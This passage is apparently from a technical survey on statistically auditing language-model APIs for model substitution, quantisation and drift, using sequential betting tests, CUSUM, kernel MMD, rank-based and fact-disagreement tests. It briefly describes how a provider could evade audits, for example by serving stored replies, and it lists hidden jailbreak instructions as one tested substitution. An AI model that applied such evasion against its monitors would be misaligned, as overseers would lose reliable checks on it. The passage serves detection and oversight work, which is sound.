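Mei and colleagues collected 143,955 responses through OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers, and from the endpoints of possible substitutes. They treated 26 endpoints as honest, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and nine serving Gemma-4-31B-it. These endpoints claimed to use at least 8-bit weights or stated no precision, documented no added system prompt, and responded to the temperature setting in a short check. Nobody verified the weights independently. The researchers sent short requests with a fixed temperature and a limit of 30 tokens per response, and longer requests with the provider's default settings and a limit of 400 tokens.

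To measure power, they simulated a provider that randomly replaces some responses with responses from real endpoints of other models. The honest responses came from the researchers' own copy of the claimed model, so the power figures leave out the effect of a real provider's settings on those responses. In the table, the substitute is either the previous release of Qwen from a third-party provider or a cheaper Gemma model.

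| | Qwen, short | Qwen, long | Gemma, short | Gemma, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest false-alarm rate at any honest endpoint | 3.5% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 6.9% |
| Atypical responses allowed out of 200 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Power with 5% replaced, 200 requests | 9% | 19% | 29% | 95% |
| Power with 10% replaced, 200 requests | 33% | 69% | 89% | 100% |
| Power with 10% replaced, 400 requests | 62% | 93% | 100% | 100% |

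The false alarm rate stayed below the researchers' limit of 10% on all 26 endpoints. When 10% of 200 responses were replaced, the test had at least 69% power in 13 of 16 settings across all the substitutes they tried. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took a few minutes on one graphics processor.

The thresholds explain why small rates of substitution are hard to detect. When a provider replaces 5% of 200 responses, only about ten come from the other model. For short Qwen responses, the test reports a change only if at least eight are atypical, so nearly all of the ten would have to be atypical unless some of the original model's responses were too.

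The test failed almost completely on long responses when the substitute was the previous Qwen release served from its developer's own platform. Its power never exceeded 7%, even with 400 requests and 25% of the responses replaced. When the third-party provider served the same release, power reached 98% at that replacement rate with only 200 requests, so how a substitute is served can matter as much as which model it is. Making more requests did not help with the developer-served version, as expected if its responses rarely score above 3, because the threshold also rises with the number of requests.

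The results also depend heavily on the list of configurations. When the researchers removed the five configurations with penalties, the false-alarm rate at the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose from 3.5% to 26.9% on short responses. They had included penalties because they had found in an earlier study that this endpoint uses one. Another endpoint openly adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short responses and 99% with long ones, although the list contained a default system prompt. The list also included models with 8-bit and 4-bit weights, so an auditor who wants to catch a provider that secretly quantises its model would have to remove them.

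Two earlier tests that compare whole texts, the rank-based uniformity test and model equality testing, had no power against 10% substitution once the researchers calibrated them to the same configurations. The company that developed API-TAIL ran this comparison, using adapted versions of both tests, short responses and 200 requests. Model equality testing got only two responses per prompt from the endpoint, but a separate check with ten, closer to the original design, also found no power against two substitutes at rates up to 25%. The wide range of acceptable temperatures probably explains much of this. API-TAIL itself had no power in three of the table's four columns when the researchers fixed the temperature at 1 instead of fitting it.

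## What changes when the test is repeated every hour?

The tests so far each check a single batch of answers, but an auditor who monitors an endpoint for a year has to run thousands of tests. On an unchanged endpoint, an hourly test at the 5% level raises about 0.05 × 8,760 = 438 false alarms a year, and the chance of at least one on a given day is 71%. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly monitoring with well-chosen prompts costs about $0.52 per endpoint per year, so false alarms are a bigger obstacle than the price of the queries.

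The auditor could make each test stricter. To limit the chance of any false alarm in the year to 5%, the auditor would need to run each hourly test at a significance level of about six in a million. Even if the auditor knows both colour distributions, each test then needs about 520 answers instead of 117, and it ignores the answers from earlier hours.

Adding each hour's answers to a growing sample and testing it again doesn't prevent false alarms from accumulating. Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969 that repeated 5% tests on accumulating normal data produce a false alarm with probability 14% after five looks, 19% after ten and 32% after fifty. The probability eventually reaches 100% because, by the law of the iterated logarithm, the gap between an average of n observations and its expected value keeps returning to about √(2 ln ln n) standard errors, which eventually exceeds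 any fixed threshold. Lindon and Malek (2020) point out in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* that an experimenter who samples until a standard test rejects is therefore certain to reject a true hypothesis.

Checking the data repeatedly can reduce the number of answers needed if the test accounts for the repeated checks. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from 1945, updates the log-likelihood ratio Λ after every answer and stops when Λ crosses an upper or lower threshold. For 5% false alarms and 20% misses, the thresholds are about 2.77 and −1.56. The colour prompt takes about 78 answers on average if the model has changed and 58 if it hasn't. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, recount the theorem that no test with the same error rates has a smaller average sample size in either case, provided the answers are independent. Tartakovsky,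 Bartroff and colleagues (2025), in *Change, dependence, and discovery*, describe how Tze Leung Lai extended the result to many kinds of dependent data when the error rates are very small.

### Quickest change detection

Wald's test assumes all the answers come from the same distribution. In monitoring, the answers come from p up to some unknown moment and from q afterwards. The auditor wants an alarm soon after that moment and few alarms before it.

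The average time to a false alarm, γ, is the expected number of answers before an alarm if nothing changes. The detection delay is the expected number of answers between the change and the alarm. In *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* (1971), Lorden judged alarm rules by their worst-case delay, which is the delay when both the moment of the change and the answers before it are as unfavourable as possible. Moshe Pollak later proposed a milder criterion that averages over the earlier answers instead of assuming the worst ones. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) describes both criteria.

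E. S. Page's CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), from 1954, keeps a running score. If the n-th answer falls in category i, the new score is

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + ln(qᵢ/pᵢ))

and the auditor reports a change when the score reaches a threshold h. In the colour example, the answers green (+0.288), blue (−0.154), blue, yellow (+0.470) and red (+0.182) take the score from 0 to 0.288, 0.134, 0, 0.470 and 0.652.

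The score never falls below zero, which makes a late change faster to detect. Without that floor, a thousand answers from the original distribution would lower the score to about −23, and it would then take about 940 answers from the new distribution to return to zero.

A threshold of h = ln γ guarantees an average time to a false alarm of at least γ, according to *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015). Lorden showed that as γ grows, the smallest possible worst-case delay is approximately

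ln γ / KL(q, p)

and that CUSUM achieves it. CUSUM is in fact exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion for every γ, as *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) notes.

If an auditor accepts one false alarm per 10,000 colour queries, the formula gives a delay of 9.21/0.0245, or about 376 queries. At one query an hour, the auditor would have a false alarm about every 14 months and would detect the change after about 16 days. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 94 queries to the delay.

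However, the formula is accurate only for very large γ and is too pessimistic here. By a normal approximation, a CUSUM with threshold 9.21 raises a false alarm less than once in 500,000 colour answers. A threshold of about 5.2 is enough for one false alarm in 10,000 answers, and it reduces the delay to about 180 queries. Simulating the unchanged model is therefore a better way to set the threshold.

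The average time to a false alarm can also be misleading. A rule that raises an alarm at the first answer with probability 90%, and otherwise waits 100,000 answers on average, also has an average of about 10,000. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) uses such a rule to show that a bound on the average isn't enough for some results. It instead requires the probability of a false alarm within the first m rounds to be at most m/A, where a larger A means stricter control.

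Like the Neyman–Pearson test, CUSUM requires a known q. If the colours move in the opposite direction, with blue rising to 0.80, each answer lowers the score by 0.07 on average and the score stays near zero. A poor model of the data also delays detection, even when the change is large. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) treats the point where a language model starts hallucinating as a change to be detected from 33 measurements per token. A CUSUM based on normal distributions took 41 tokens to detect it, far more than the theoretical minimum, because the measurements were not normally distributed.

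### Betting against "no change"

An auditor who doesn't know q can learn it from the answers while testing. To control false alarms, the auditor must decide how to weigh each answer before seeing it, a rule that can be stated precisely as a betting game.

A bettor starts with one unit of money. Before each answer, the bettor divides the money among the four colours in shares b₁, …, b₄, and the share on the colour that comes up is paid at odds of 1/pᵢ. The bettor's wealth is therefore multiplied by bᵢ/pᵢ. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is

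Σ pᵢ · bᵢ/pᵢ = Σ bᵢ = 1

so no strategy makes money on average. The wealth is an example of an e-process, a quantity that is never negative and whose expected value under the hypothesis of no change is at most one, whatever rule the auditor uses to stop. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that under this hypothesis

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

To see why, suppose the bettor quits when their wealth reaches 1/α. The expected wealth is still at most one, and the games that reach 1/α contribute at least 1/α times their probability to it, so that probability is at most α. An auditor who reports a change when the wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often they check.

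Lindon and Malek place the bets by smoothing the counts. The bettor starts with some imaginary answers and always bets in proportion to the imaginary and real answers so far. With 20 imaginary answers in the old proportions (14 blue, three green, two red and one yellow), the first few steps might be these:

| Answer | Share staked on it | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 3/20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
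| Yellow | 1/21 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Blue | 14/22 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Green | 4/23 | 1.16 | 1.00 |
| Yellow | 2/24 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

The first bet can't gain or lose money, because the shares equal the old probabilities. The second yellow pays well because the first doubled the bettor's stock of yellow answers. The final wealth depends only on how many times each answer appeared. It equals the average likelihood of the answers over a Dirichlet distribution of possible q's, divided by their likelihood under p.

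Lindon and Malek prove that if the true distribution is q, the logarithm of the bettor's wealth grows by KL(q, p) per answer in the long run. The bettor therefore eventually detects any change, but learning q takes time. The table shows when each method would report a change if the answers arrived in exactly the new proportions.

| Method, at the 5% level | Answers | Looks allowed |
|---|---|---|
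| Pearson's test, old distribution known | 148 | One |
| Betting, both distributions known | 122 | Unlimited |
| Betting, 20 imaginary answers in the old proportions | about 340 | Unlimited |
| Betting, one imaginary answer per colour | about 450 | Unlimited |

Real samples are noisier, so the betting alarms come earlier on average. Starting near the old distribution helps here because the change is small, and Lindon and Malek recommend it for small changes. They simulated 10,000 runs without a change. Stopping at the first chi-square p-value below 0.05 gave 654 false rejections, while the betting test gave 37. Longer runs would keep adding false rejections for the chi-square test, but the betting test would average at most 500, however long the runs were.

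The same game can work without a known reference. At any time, the distributions against which the bettor hasn't yet reached 20 form a confidence set, and the probability that the true distribution is in all of these sets is at least 95%. If sets from different times have no distribution in common, the true distribution has probably changed. Lindon and Malek found such sets in a comparison of two sign-up pages at a streaming company, where the sign-up rates varied over time.

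They also give a method for an auditor who has access to a trusted endpoint. The auditor tosses a coin before each query to choose between that endpoint and the one being tested. If both are equally likely to answer yellow, each yellow answer is equally likely to have come from either, whatever the probability of yellow. The auditor can therefore bet on which endpoint the next yellow answer will come from.

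The bets are fair only if the next answer has distribution p given everything that came before. If a cache repeats the last reply, a bettor can predict the next answer and win money even though the model hasn't changed. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that dependence is normal in deployed systems because conversation history, tools and user feedback link one response to the next. An auditor can avoid much of this dependence by sending every prompt in a fresh session, but that doesn't prevent caching.

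A bettor can also profit from harmless variation. One who knew the rounding difference in the example from Yuan and colleagues would reach 20 after about 1,500 answers. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) lets the auditor choose beforehand how large a difference in behaviour to tolerate. The auditor sends each prompt to a baseline model and a second model and scores both responses for some behaviour, and a neural network learns to bet on the difference between the scores.

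### Late changes and estimated references

A bettor who has seen 10,000 unchanged answers adapts slowly. Another 376 answers from the new distribution lower the share bet on blue only from 0.70 to about 0.696. This slowness is partly unavoidable. If a rule has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, its average time to a false alarm is infinite, so by Lorden's bound its worst-case delay in detecting a change has no limit. An auditor who wants to limit that delay has to accept occasional false alarms.

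The solution is to start a new game with one fresh unit before every answer and add up the wealth of all the games:

Mₙ = (1 + Mₙ₋₁) · (multiplier for answer n)

If nothing has changed, M grows on average by at most one unit per answer, so its expected value at the alarm is at most the expected number of answers up to then. If the alarm sounds when M reaches γ, the expected number of answers before a false alarm is therefore at least γ. Statisticians call M an e-detector. When the multipliers are likelihood ratios, the same guarantee holds for CUSUM, because it tracks only the richest game and so can't reach γ before the total M does. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) combines such restarts with bets that adapt to the failures found so far.

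An estimated reference can break the false-alarm guarantee, because a bettor who learns the sampling error in the stored frequencies will profit from it even if the model hasn't changed. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* by hiding the stored sample from the bettor, who chooses what to measure using only the monitored stream. They prove that the average time to a false alarm then approaches its guaranteed level as the stored sample grows. In their experiments, 30 stored examples were enough.

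The method was tested on restaurant reviews, bird photographs and clinical notes. The share of reviews that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The bettor that detected this change fastest used a language model to propose yes/no questions about the text. It soon found a question that captured the change, and was only slightly slower than a monitor that was given the direction of the change. An AI scribe drafted the clinical notes for doctors in the 60 days before and after a known update. On these notes, bettors that used embeddings (numerical summaries of a text), with or without the questions, were faster than those that used questions alone, probably because the update changed the notes in many ways at once. On both the reviews and the notes, the adaptive bettors outperformed monitors whose measure was fixed beforehand.

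### Many endpoints and prompts

Suppose an auditor watches 500 endpoints, each with one false alarm per 10,000 queries. If every endpoint gets one query an hour, the auditor sees a false alarm about every 20 hours. To reduce this to one per 10,000 hours across all endpoints, the auditor has to raise each endpoint's threshold to ln(5,000,000). By Lorden's formula, the detection delay for the colour prompt then grows from 376 to about 630 queries. The increase is modest because it depends on the logarithm of the number of endpoints.

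An auditor who publishes a list of suspect providers may care more about the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported endpoints that are unchanged. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg introduced this criterion in 1995 with a procedure for p-values, and Ruodu Wang and Aaditya Ramdas published a version for betting wealth in 2022. With m endpoints, the auditor ranks them by wealth, finds the largest r for which the r-th highest wealth is at least m/(αr), and reports the top r.

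For example, suppose the five highest wealths among 100 endpoints are 2,500, 1,200, 700, 510 and 90, and α is 5%. The thresholds for r = 1 to 5 are 2,000, 1,000, 667, 500 and 400, so the auditor reports four endpoints. With a Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of tests, each endpoint would need a wealth of 2,000, and the auditor would report only one.

To prove this, suppose the auditor reports r endpoints. Each has a wealth of at least m/(αr), so 1/r is at most α/m times its wealth. Each unchanged endpoint on the list adds 1/r to the share of false reports, so that share is at most α/m times the total wealth of all unchanged endpoints. There are at most m of these, each with an expected wealth of at most one, so the expected share is at most α. The proof doesn't require the endpoints to be independent, which is useful because many providers run the same software. But the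 auditor has to use each endpoint's current wealth, since the highest wealth an endpoint has ever reached can have an expected value above one.

An auditor testing several prompts on one endpoint can average the wealths of separate games, and the average is still an e-process if each game stays fair given the answers to all the prompts. If only one of ten prompts reveals the change, averaging reduces the wealth by at most a factor of ten, which takes about 94 more answers to a prompt like the colour one to make up. The auditor can instead use a single bettor who carries the same money from prompt to prompt. This accumulates evidence faster when most prompts reveal the change, but the bettor tends to lose money on prompts that don't.

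### Monitoring the judge and rationing the checks

Companies often have a strong language model grade their product's answers, and investigate when the average grade falls. But the grading model can change too. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) guards against this with 200 fixed items that humans have rated. The current grading model repeatedly re-scores these items, and a bettor bets against the hypothesis that the gap between its scores and the human ones is unchanged. The product can't affect the fixed items, so an alarm from this test suggests that the grading model has changed.

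Li simulated 60 streams of 1,200 items for each condition and used every fifth position to re-score a fixed item. In one condition, a newer and slightly more lenient version of Google's Gemini replaced the judge after 300 items. The table compares the betting test with two alternatives on HelpSteer2, a set of rated assistant responses.

| Method | Streams with a false alarm when nothing changed | New judge detected |
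|---|---|---|
| Betting test | 3% | 97% |
| z-test on a moving window, repeated at every score | 75% | 73% |
| Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM | 8% | 8% |

The z-test, which Li describes as the usual industry practice, raised 16 of its 60 alarms before the change happened. The Page–Hinkley test kept false alarms low but missed nearly all the changes. It did better on a second dataset of summaries, where it detected 40% of the changes and the betting test detected 83%. Different tuning might have narrowed the gap. The betting test took a median of 498 items, or about 100 re-scored items, to detect the new judge.

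When Li gave the judge a stricter grading prompt, the full system correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. With only 50 fixed items, re-scored a quarter as often, it wrongly attributed 48 of 60 simulated changes in the judge to the product, because the product alarm went off first. An endpoint auditor who uses a language model to sort answers into categories has the same problem, and could check for it by regularly re-sorting a fixed set of stored answers.

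Li also found that when quality fell in only one topic, a single game that pooled all topics never detected the drop, but separate games for each topic did with the same budget.

Cao studies how to ration checks when a monitor sees every input to a model but must pay to learn whether an output was wrong. In census data, inputs from Washington, DC, and South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, but the model's error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in Washington, DC, and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. A change in the inputs alone therefore can't justify an alarm.

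Cao proves that if the monitor may check only a fraction b of outputs while the error rate is acceptable, and decides when to check using only earlier results, the worst-case delay includes a wait of about 1/b rounds for the next check. Suppose the acceptable error rate is 10%, the actual rate rises to 20%, and A is 10,000. Detection takes about 207 rounds if the monitor checks every output, and the bound adds about 100 rounds if it normally checks 1%. The added delay can be this small only because the monitor may check more often once errors appear. At a constant 1%, collecting 207 checks would take over 20,000 rounds.

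A monitor can avoid the wait by running extra checks when the inputs change, but a harmless change can then make it check almost everything. An endpoint auditor chooses the prompts, so it has no such early signal, but it can still sample slowly at first and speed up when the wealth starts to rise. The guarantee holds as long as the auditor decides whether to send each query before seeing its answer.

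## What have audits that compare whole texts found?

Long replies almost never repeat exactly, so an auditor of whole texts can measure how similar they are instead of counting matches. Two replies that share 40 of their 50 words then count as evidence even though they are not identical. However, some changes go undetected, because a given measure of similarity can fail to distinguish two different distributions over texts.

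### From matches to similarity

A kernel is a function k(y, y′) that assigns a similarity to any two texts. It does this by turning each text into a list of numbers, called features, and adding up the products of the two texts' features. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, measure the distance between the average features of two distributions. They call it the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, and its square is

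MMD² = E k(y, y′) + E k(z, z′) − 2 E k(y, z)

where y and y′ are independent texts from one distribution and z and z′ are independent texts from the other. If texts from the same source resemble each other more than texts from different sources do, MMD² is positive.

With a kernel that equals 1 for identical texts and 0 for all others, MMD² = Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)², and the test reduces to counting matches. Gao and colleagues got better results with the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two texts have the same token. Its features indicate which token is at each position, so MMD² is the sum of the squared changes in each token's probability at each position.

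Suppose an auditor has three earlier and three current replies to a question about a colour:

| Earlier | Current |
|---|---|
| It is blue | That looks green |
| It is green | That is green |
| It looks blue | That looks red |

The three pairs of earlier replies agree in 2, 2 and 1 positions, an average of 5/3. The current pairs have the same average. The nine pairs that combine an earlier reply with a current one agree in six positions altogether, an average of 2/3. The estimate of MMD² is therefore

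5/3 + 5/3 − 2 · 2/3 = 2

This estimate is unbiased because it never compares a reply with itself. Adding up the squared differences in word frequencies at each position would give 2.89, but that method gives estimates that are too high on average.

There are ten ways to divide the six replies into two groups of three, and the actual division has the highest MMD². The permutation p-value is therefore 0.1, the lowest possible with six replies. No two of the replies are identical, so a test that counts exact matches gives zero for every division.

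### What the auditor gains and gives up

The gain can be very large. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens, choosing each one independently from two equally likely options. Two replies are identical about once in 10¹⁵ pairs. If the probabilities change to 60% and 40% at every position, a test using the Hamming kernel detects the change with 80% power from about 30 replies per version of the model.

But the kernel compares each position separately. Suppose a model used to answer "red car" or "blue bike" equally often and now answers "red bike" or "blue car", also equally often. Each word is as likely at its position as before, so MMD² is zero and the test can't detect the change, however many replies it uses. Yet the total variation distance is 1, and a person would notice the change after reading a few replies.

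The permutation test's guarantee against false alarms still holds, because it applies to any statistic. In *Minimax optimality of permutation tests*, Kim, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2020) showed that shuffling need not reduce power much. They proved that the statistic Z, which compares matches within and between samples, keeps its minimax rate with a permutation threshold if the sample sizes follow a Poisson distribution. This fills the gap that Balakrishnan and Wasserman pointed out.

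That result is little help with whole texts, because the minimax rate for them requires more replies than anyone could collect. The Hamming kernel has no such guarantee, since it misses some changes completely. Universal kernels give an MMD of zero only if the two distributions are identical, so with enough samples they detect every change. Gretton's group shows with an example that even this property guarantees nothing at a fixed sample size.

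Suppose a provider generates 62,500 replies to a prompt, saves them in a file, then switches off the model and answers each request with a random reply from the file. An auditor who collects 250 replies has a more than 60% chance of never receiving the same stored reply twice, and the sample then looks exactly like one from the model. On average over such files, no test's power can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than 40 percentage points.

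An auditor therefore has to choose a kernel that suits the likely changes. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) describes one method, which is to find the kernel with the highest signal-to-noise ratio on one part of the data and run the test on the rest. Choosing the kernel on the same data as the test would invalidate the p-value, unless the auditor repeated the choice for every shuffle.

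### Model Equality Testing

Gao and colleagues tried the Hamming kernel on models they had altered themselves. Each prompt asked the model to continue a 100-character fragment from Wikipedia in English, German, Spanish, French or Russian. Each test used 25 such prompts and 250 replies from each side, an average of ten per prompt, with at most 50 tokens per reply and a temperature of 1. The kernel compares only replies to the same prompt.

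The reference was one of five Llama and Mistral models with 32-bit weights. The altered versions had either 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit weights or a watermark, which is a slight bias towards certain tokens that lets a provider recognise its own text. At the 5% level, the test had a median power of 77.4% across these alterations.

The table compares the Hamming kernel with exact matching for Llama-3 8B, on the Wikipedia prompts and on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

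| Alteration | Wikipedia, Hamming | Wikipedia, exact match | Code, Hamming | Code, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 100% | 4% | 99% | 46% |
| 4-bit weights | 93% | 5% | 100% | 77% |
| 8-bit weights | 79% | 4% | 32% | 16% |

Exact matching was useless on the Wikipedia prompts but did fairly well on code, probably because short programs repeat more often than prose. Two classical multinomial tests, one based on absolute differences and one on a chi-square statistic, also lost power quickly once replies were longer than about five tokens.

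Power also depended heavily on the model. The test always detected 8-bit weights in the two 70-billion-parameter models, but in Llama-3.1 8B it detected them only 8% of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate.

The Hamming kernel did worst on 16-bit weights, where the classical tests overtook it and reached full power as the samples grew towards 100 replies per prompt. Some of that may be an artefact of the simulation, which drew replies with replacement from stored collections of 15,000 per prompt for the reference and 5,000 for each altered version. With 100 replies per prompt, the same stored reply would be drawn twice in about 33 pairs, all of them within a sample and none between the two. In a test that counts exact matches, these repeats would count as evidence of a change. The effect is negligible with ten replies per prompt, so it does not affect the main result.

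The test also detected fine-tuning (further training on new examples) more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the new examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It always detected when one model replaced another, except when both models were from the Llama family, where its detection rate could be as low as 53%.

### The Llama endpoints of summer 2024

In July and August 2024, the same researchers tested 31 endpoints at nine companies, which served four Llama models with 8 or 70 billion parameters. For the smaller models, they added 20 programming problems and 20 chat prompts, with replies of up to 250 tokens. They flagged an endpoint only if its replies differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of the published weights, at the 1% significance level and in at least five of ten repeated tests. Each audit with one set of prompts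 cost less than a dollar.

Eleven endpoints failed: all four at Amazon Bedrock, all four at Perplexity, two at Groq and one at Fireworks. Some differences were large. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from the published weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and it solved none of the programming problems, while the reference solved 17%.

A failed test did not always mean a worse model, however. Amazon's Llama-3.1 8B failed but solved 52% of the problems, while the 16-bit version, which the test treats as acceptable, solved only 39%. The 32-bit reference solved 67%. With only 20 problems, these accuracies are weak evidence of how well the models program in general.

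The 20 endpoints that passed were not necessarily faithful either. Endpoints return text instead of tokens, so the audit had to compare replies character by character, and this reduces power. In simulations of the full audit, the test always caught 4-bit weights but never caught 8-bit weights in Llama-3 8B. Together AI, which disclosed that it quantised its models, passed on all four. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, which the paper states.)

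These results describe the endpoints only as they were when tested. Anyscale, one of the nine companies, withdrew its endpoints during the study, and the others have had more than two years to change theirs.

### Ranking each reply

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* reduces each reply to a single number. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and, at each position in the reply, ranks all tokens from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the reply's tokens. A reply that always uses the most likely token scores 0, and unusual word choices raise the score.

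For each prompt, the auditor gets one reply from the endpoint and generates 100 with the local model. If the endpoint serves the same model with the same settings, its reply is just one more draw from the same distribution. Among the 101 scores, it is equally likely to be the lowest, the highest or anything in between, whatever the distribution of scores looks like. After breaking ties at random, the share r of local replies with lower scores is therefore almost uniform between 0 and 1. (*API-TAIL* uses a slightly different formula that makes it exactly uniform.)

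The auditor repeats this for n = 100 prompts, sorts the ranks and compares them with evenly spaced values, using the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

where r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest rank. The 5% threshold is about 0.46. With only four prompts, ranks of 0.60, 0.75, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.47, because the endpoint's replies are consistently less typical than the local ones.

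The test needs only one query per prompt, so the auditor can send ordinary user questions, which a provider is less likely to recognise as an audit. It also needs the claimed model's weights, so it can't be used on closed models. It misses any change that doesn't alter the distribution of scores. Because it pools the ranks, it can also miss a change that makes replies more typical on half of the prompts and less typical on the other half, much as pooled counts hid the swap between two yes/no questions.

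The researchers measured power while replacing a growing share of the endpoint's replies, from none to all, and averaged it over all shares. A test that detected every substitution would score 1, and one that raised an alarm 5% of the time whether or not replies were replaced would score 0.05. Both tests in the table made 100 queries to the endpoint.

| Substitute | Rank-based test | Hamming MMD |
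|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Hidden jailbreak instructions | 0.86–0.90 | 0.75–0.82 |

Neither test reliably detects 8-bit weights. The rank-based test is usually better at detecting the other substitutes, but the comparison somewhat favours it. The rank-based test used 100 prompts, while the MMD test used ten prompts with ten replies each, and Gao and colleagues had found that the MMD test gains power with more prompts when the number of replies per prompt stays the same.

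On live endpoints the two tests mostly agreed, except for Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service, where the MMD test reported a difference in 100% of repeated trials and the rank-based test in 19%. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each reply. This moved every character by one position, so the Hamming kernel found few matches between the two sets of replies. When the researchers put the space back, the MMD test's rate fell to 21%.

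### Counting disagreements about facts

Both tests check whether the distribution of texts has changed. KBF, from Fang and colleagues, checks only whether a reseller's endpoint gets the same facts right and wrong as the official one. It counts disagreements with stored answers, so the auditor does not need the model's weights.

The auditor first has the official model, which serves as the reference, propose obscure facts with numerical answers, and keeps the questions that it answers the same way under several prompts and settings. The answers may be wrong, as long as they are consistent. How well the questions distinguish models depends on how obscure the facts are. In tests with four models, other models gave the same answer as the reference to 78–96% of questions about well-known facts, so these questions barely distinguish models. On the most obscure facts, the reference repeated its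 earlier answers only 39–45% of the time. On moderately obscure facts, it repeated its earlier answers 84–93% of the time, and other models gave the same answers as the reference 44–79% of the time.

To set a threshold, the auditor asks the official endpoint all the questions again. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer to three of 224 questions (1.3%), which puts the 99% upper confidence limit for its rate of disagreement at about 4.4%. If disagreements follow a binomial distribution with that rate, the probability of 16 or more is below 5%. The auditor therefore flags a reseller with 16 or more disagreements, or about 7% of the questions.

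The binomial calculation assumes that the answers are independent. This is doubtful because one request can contain up to ten questions, and the reseller may send the whole request to another model. To detect partial substitution, the researchers use a permutation test that treats each request as one observation. In simulations with two rounds of questions, the test reached 95% power once the reseller replaced 15% to 55% of requests, depending on the pair of models.

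KBF detected all 155 full substitutions by a model in the same or a lower price tier, with no false alarms in 16 comparisons of an endpoint with itself. Zero out of 16 is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 17%. A further experiment compared KBF with Model Equality Testing on five models under six configurations, which varied the temperature, hidden instructions and added documents. Both methods caught all 60 substitutions. In 30 trials with the right model, KBF raised no false alarms and Model Equality Testing raised 29.

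Whether those 29 were mistakes depends on what the audit is for. A hidden instruction changes the distribution of replies, which Model Equality Testing is meant to detect. A customer who only wants to know which model is answering would prefer KBF. But KBF would miss a change to the model's tone, its willingness to refuse or the quality of its longer answers if the model's memory for obscure numbers stayed the same.

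Six of the seven flagged reseller endpoints in the main sample were advertised as serving Claude models. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price. KBF flagged the cheaper version on five of these platforms and the more expensive version on one. This pattern would fit resellers saving money on the customers who pay the least.

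## How much does it help to choose the prompts or to see the probabilities?

The analysis so far has taken the prompt as given, but an auditor can choose it, can often set the temperature, and on some endpoints can read the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These options can reduce the number of queries needed far more than a better test can. One very small change takes about 250,000 answers to detect at temperature 1, but only 27 at temperature 0.01 if the prompt leaves the model's top two tokens exactly tied.

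### What exact probabilities would be worth

Canonne and Rubinfeld (2014), in *Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data*, study a tester who can draw samples and also look up the probability of any outcome. To compare two unknown distributions p and q, the tester draws an answer from p, looks up its probability under both, and reports a change if the two probabilities differ. The answers that are less likely under q have a total probability under p of at least TV(p, q), so if TV(p, q) = ε, each draw reveals the change with probability at least ε. About 3/ε draws give 95% power. For ε = 0.1 this is 30 draws, however many categories there are. Without lookups, a two-sample test for the same change over 100,000 possible tokens requires on the order of 46,000 answers from each distribution.

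Lookups also make it cheap to measure the size of a change, because total variation is an average over draws from p:

TV(p, q) = E[max(0, 1 − qᵢ/pᵢ)]

In the colour example, a blue answer contributes 1 − 0.60/0.70 = 0.143 and the other colours contribute nothing. Blue comes up 70% of the time, so the average is 0.10. Each contribution lies between 0 and 1, so the number of draws needed doesn't depend on k. About 3,000 draws are enough to distinguish a distance of 0.05 from one of 0.10 with 95% confidence. The lower bound for the same task with 100,000 tokens and no lookups was of order 250,000 draws.

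A real endpoint returns only the top few probabilities, and they fluctuate slightly between identical requests. A test that flags any difference would therefore report a change for every provider. The averaging method is safer because Canonne and Rubinfeld show that it still works if each probability is accurate to within a small factor.

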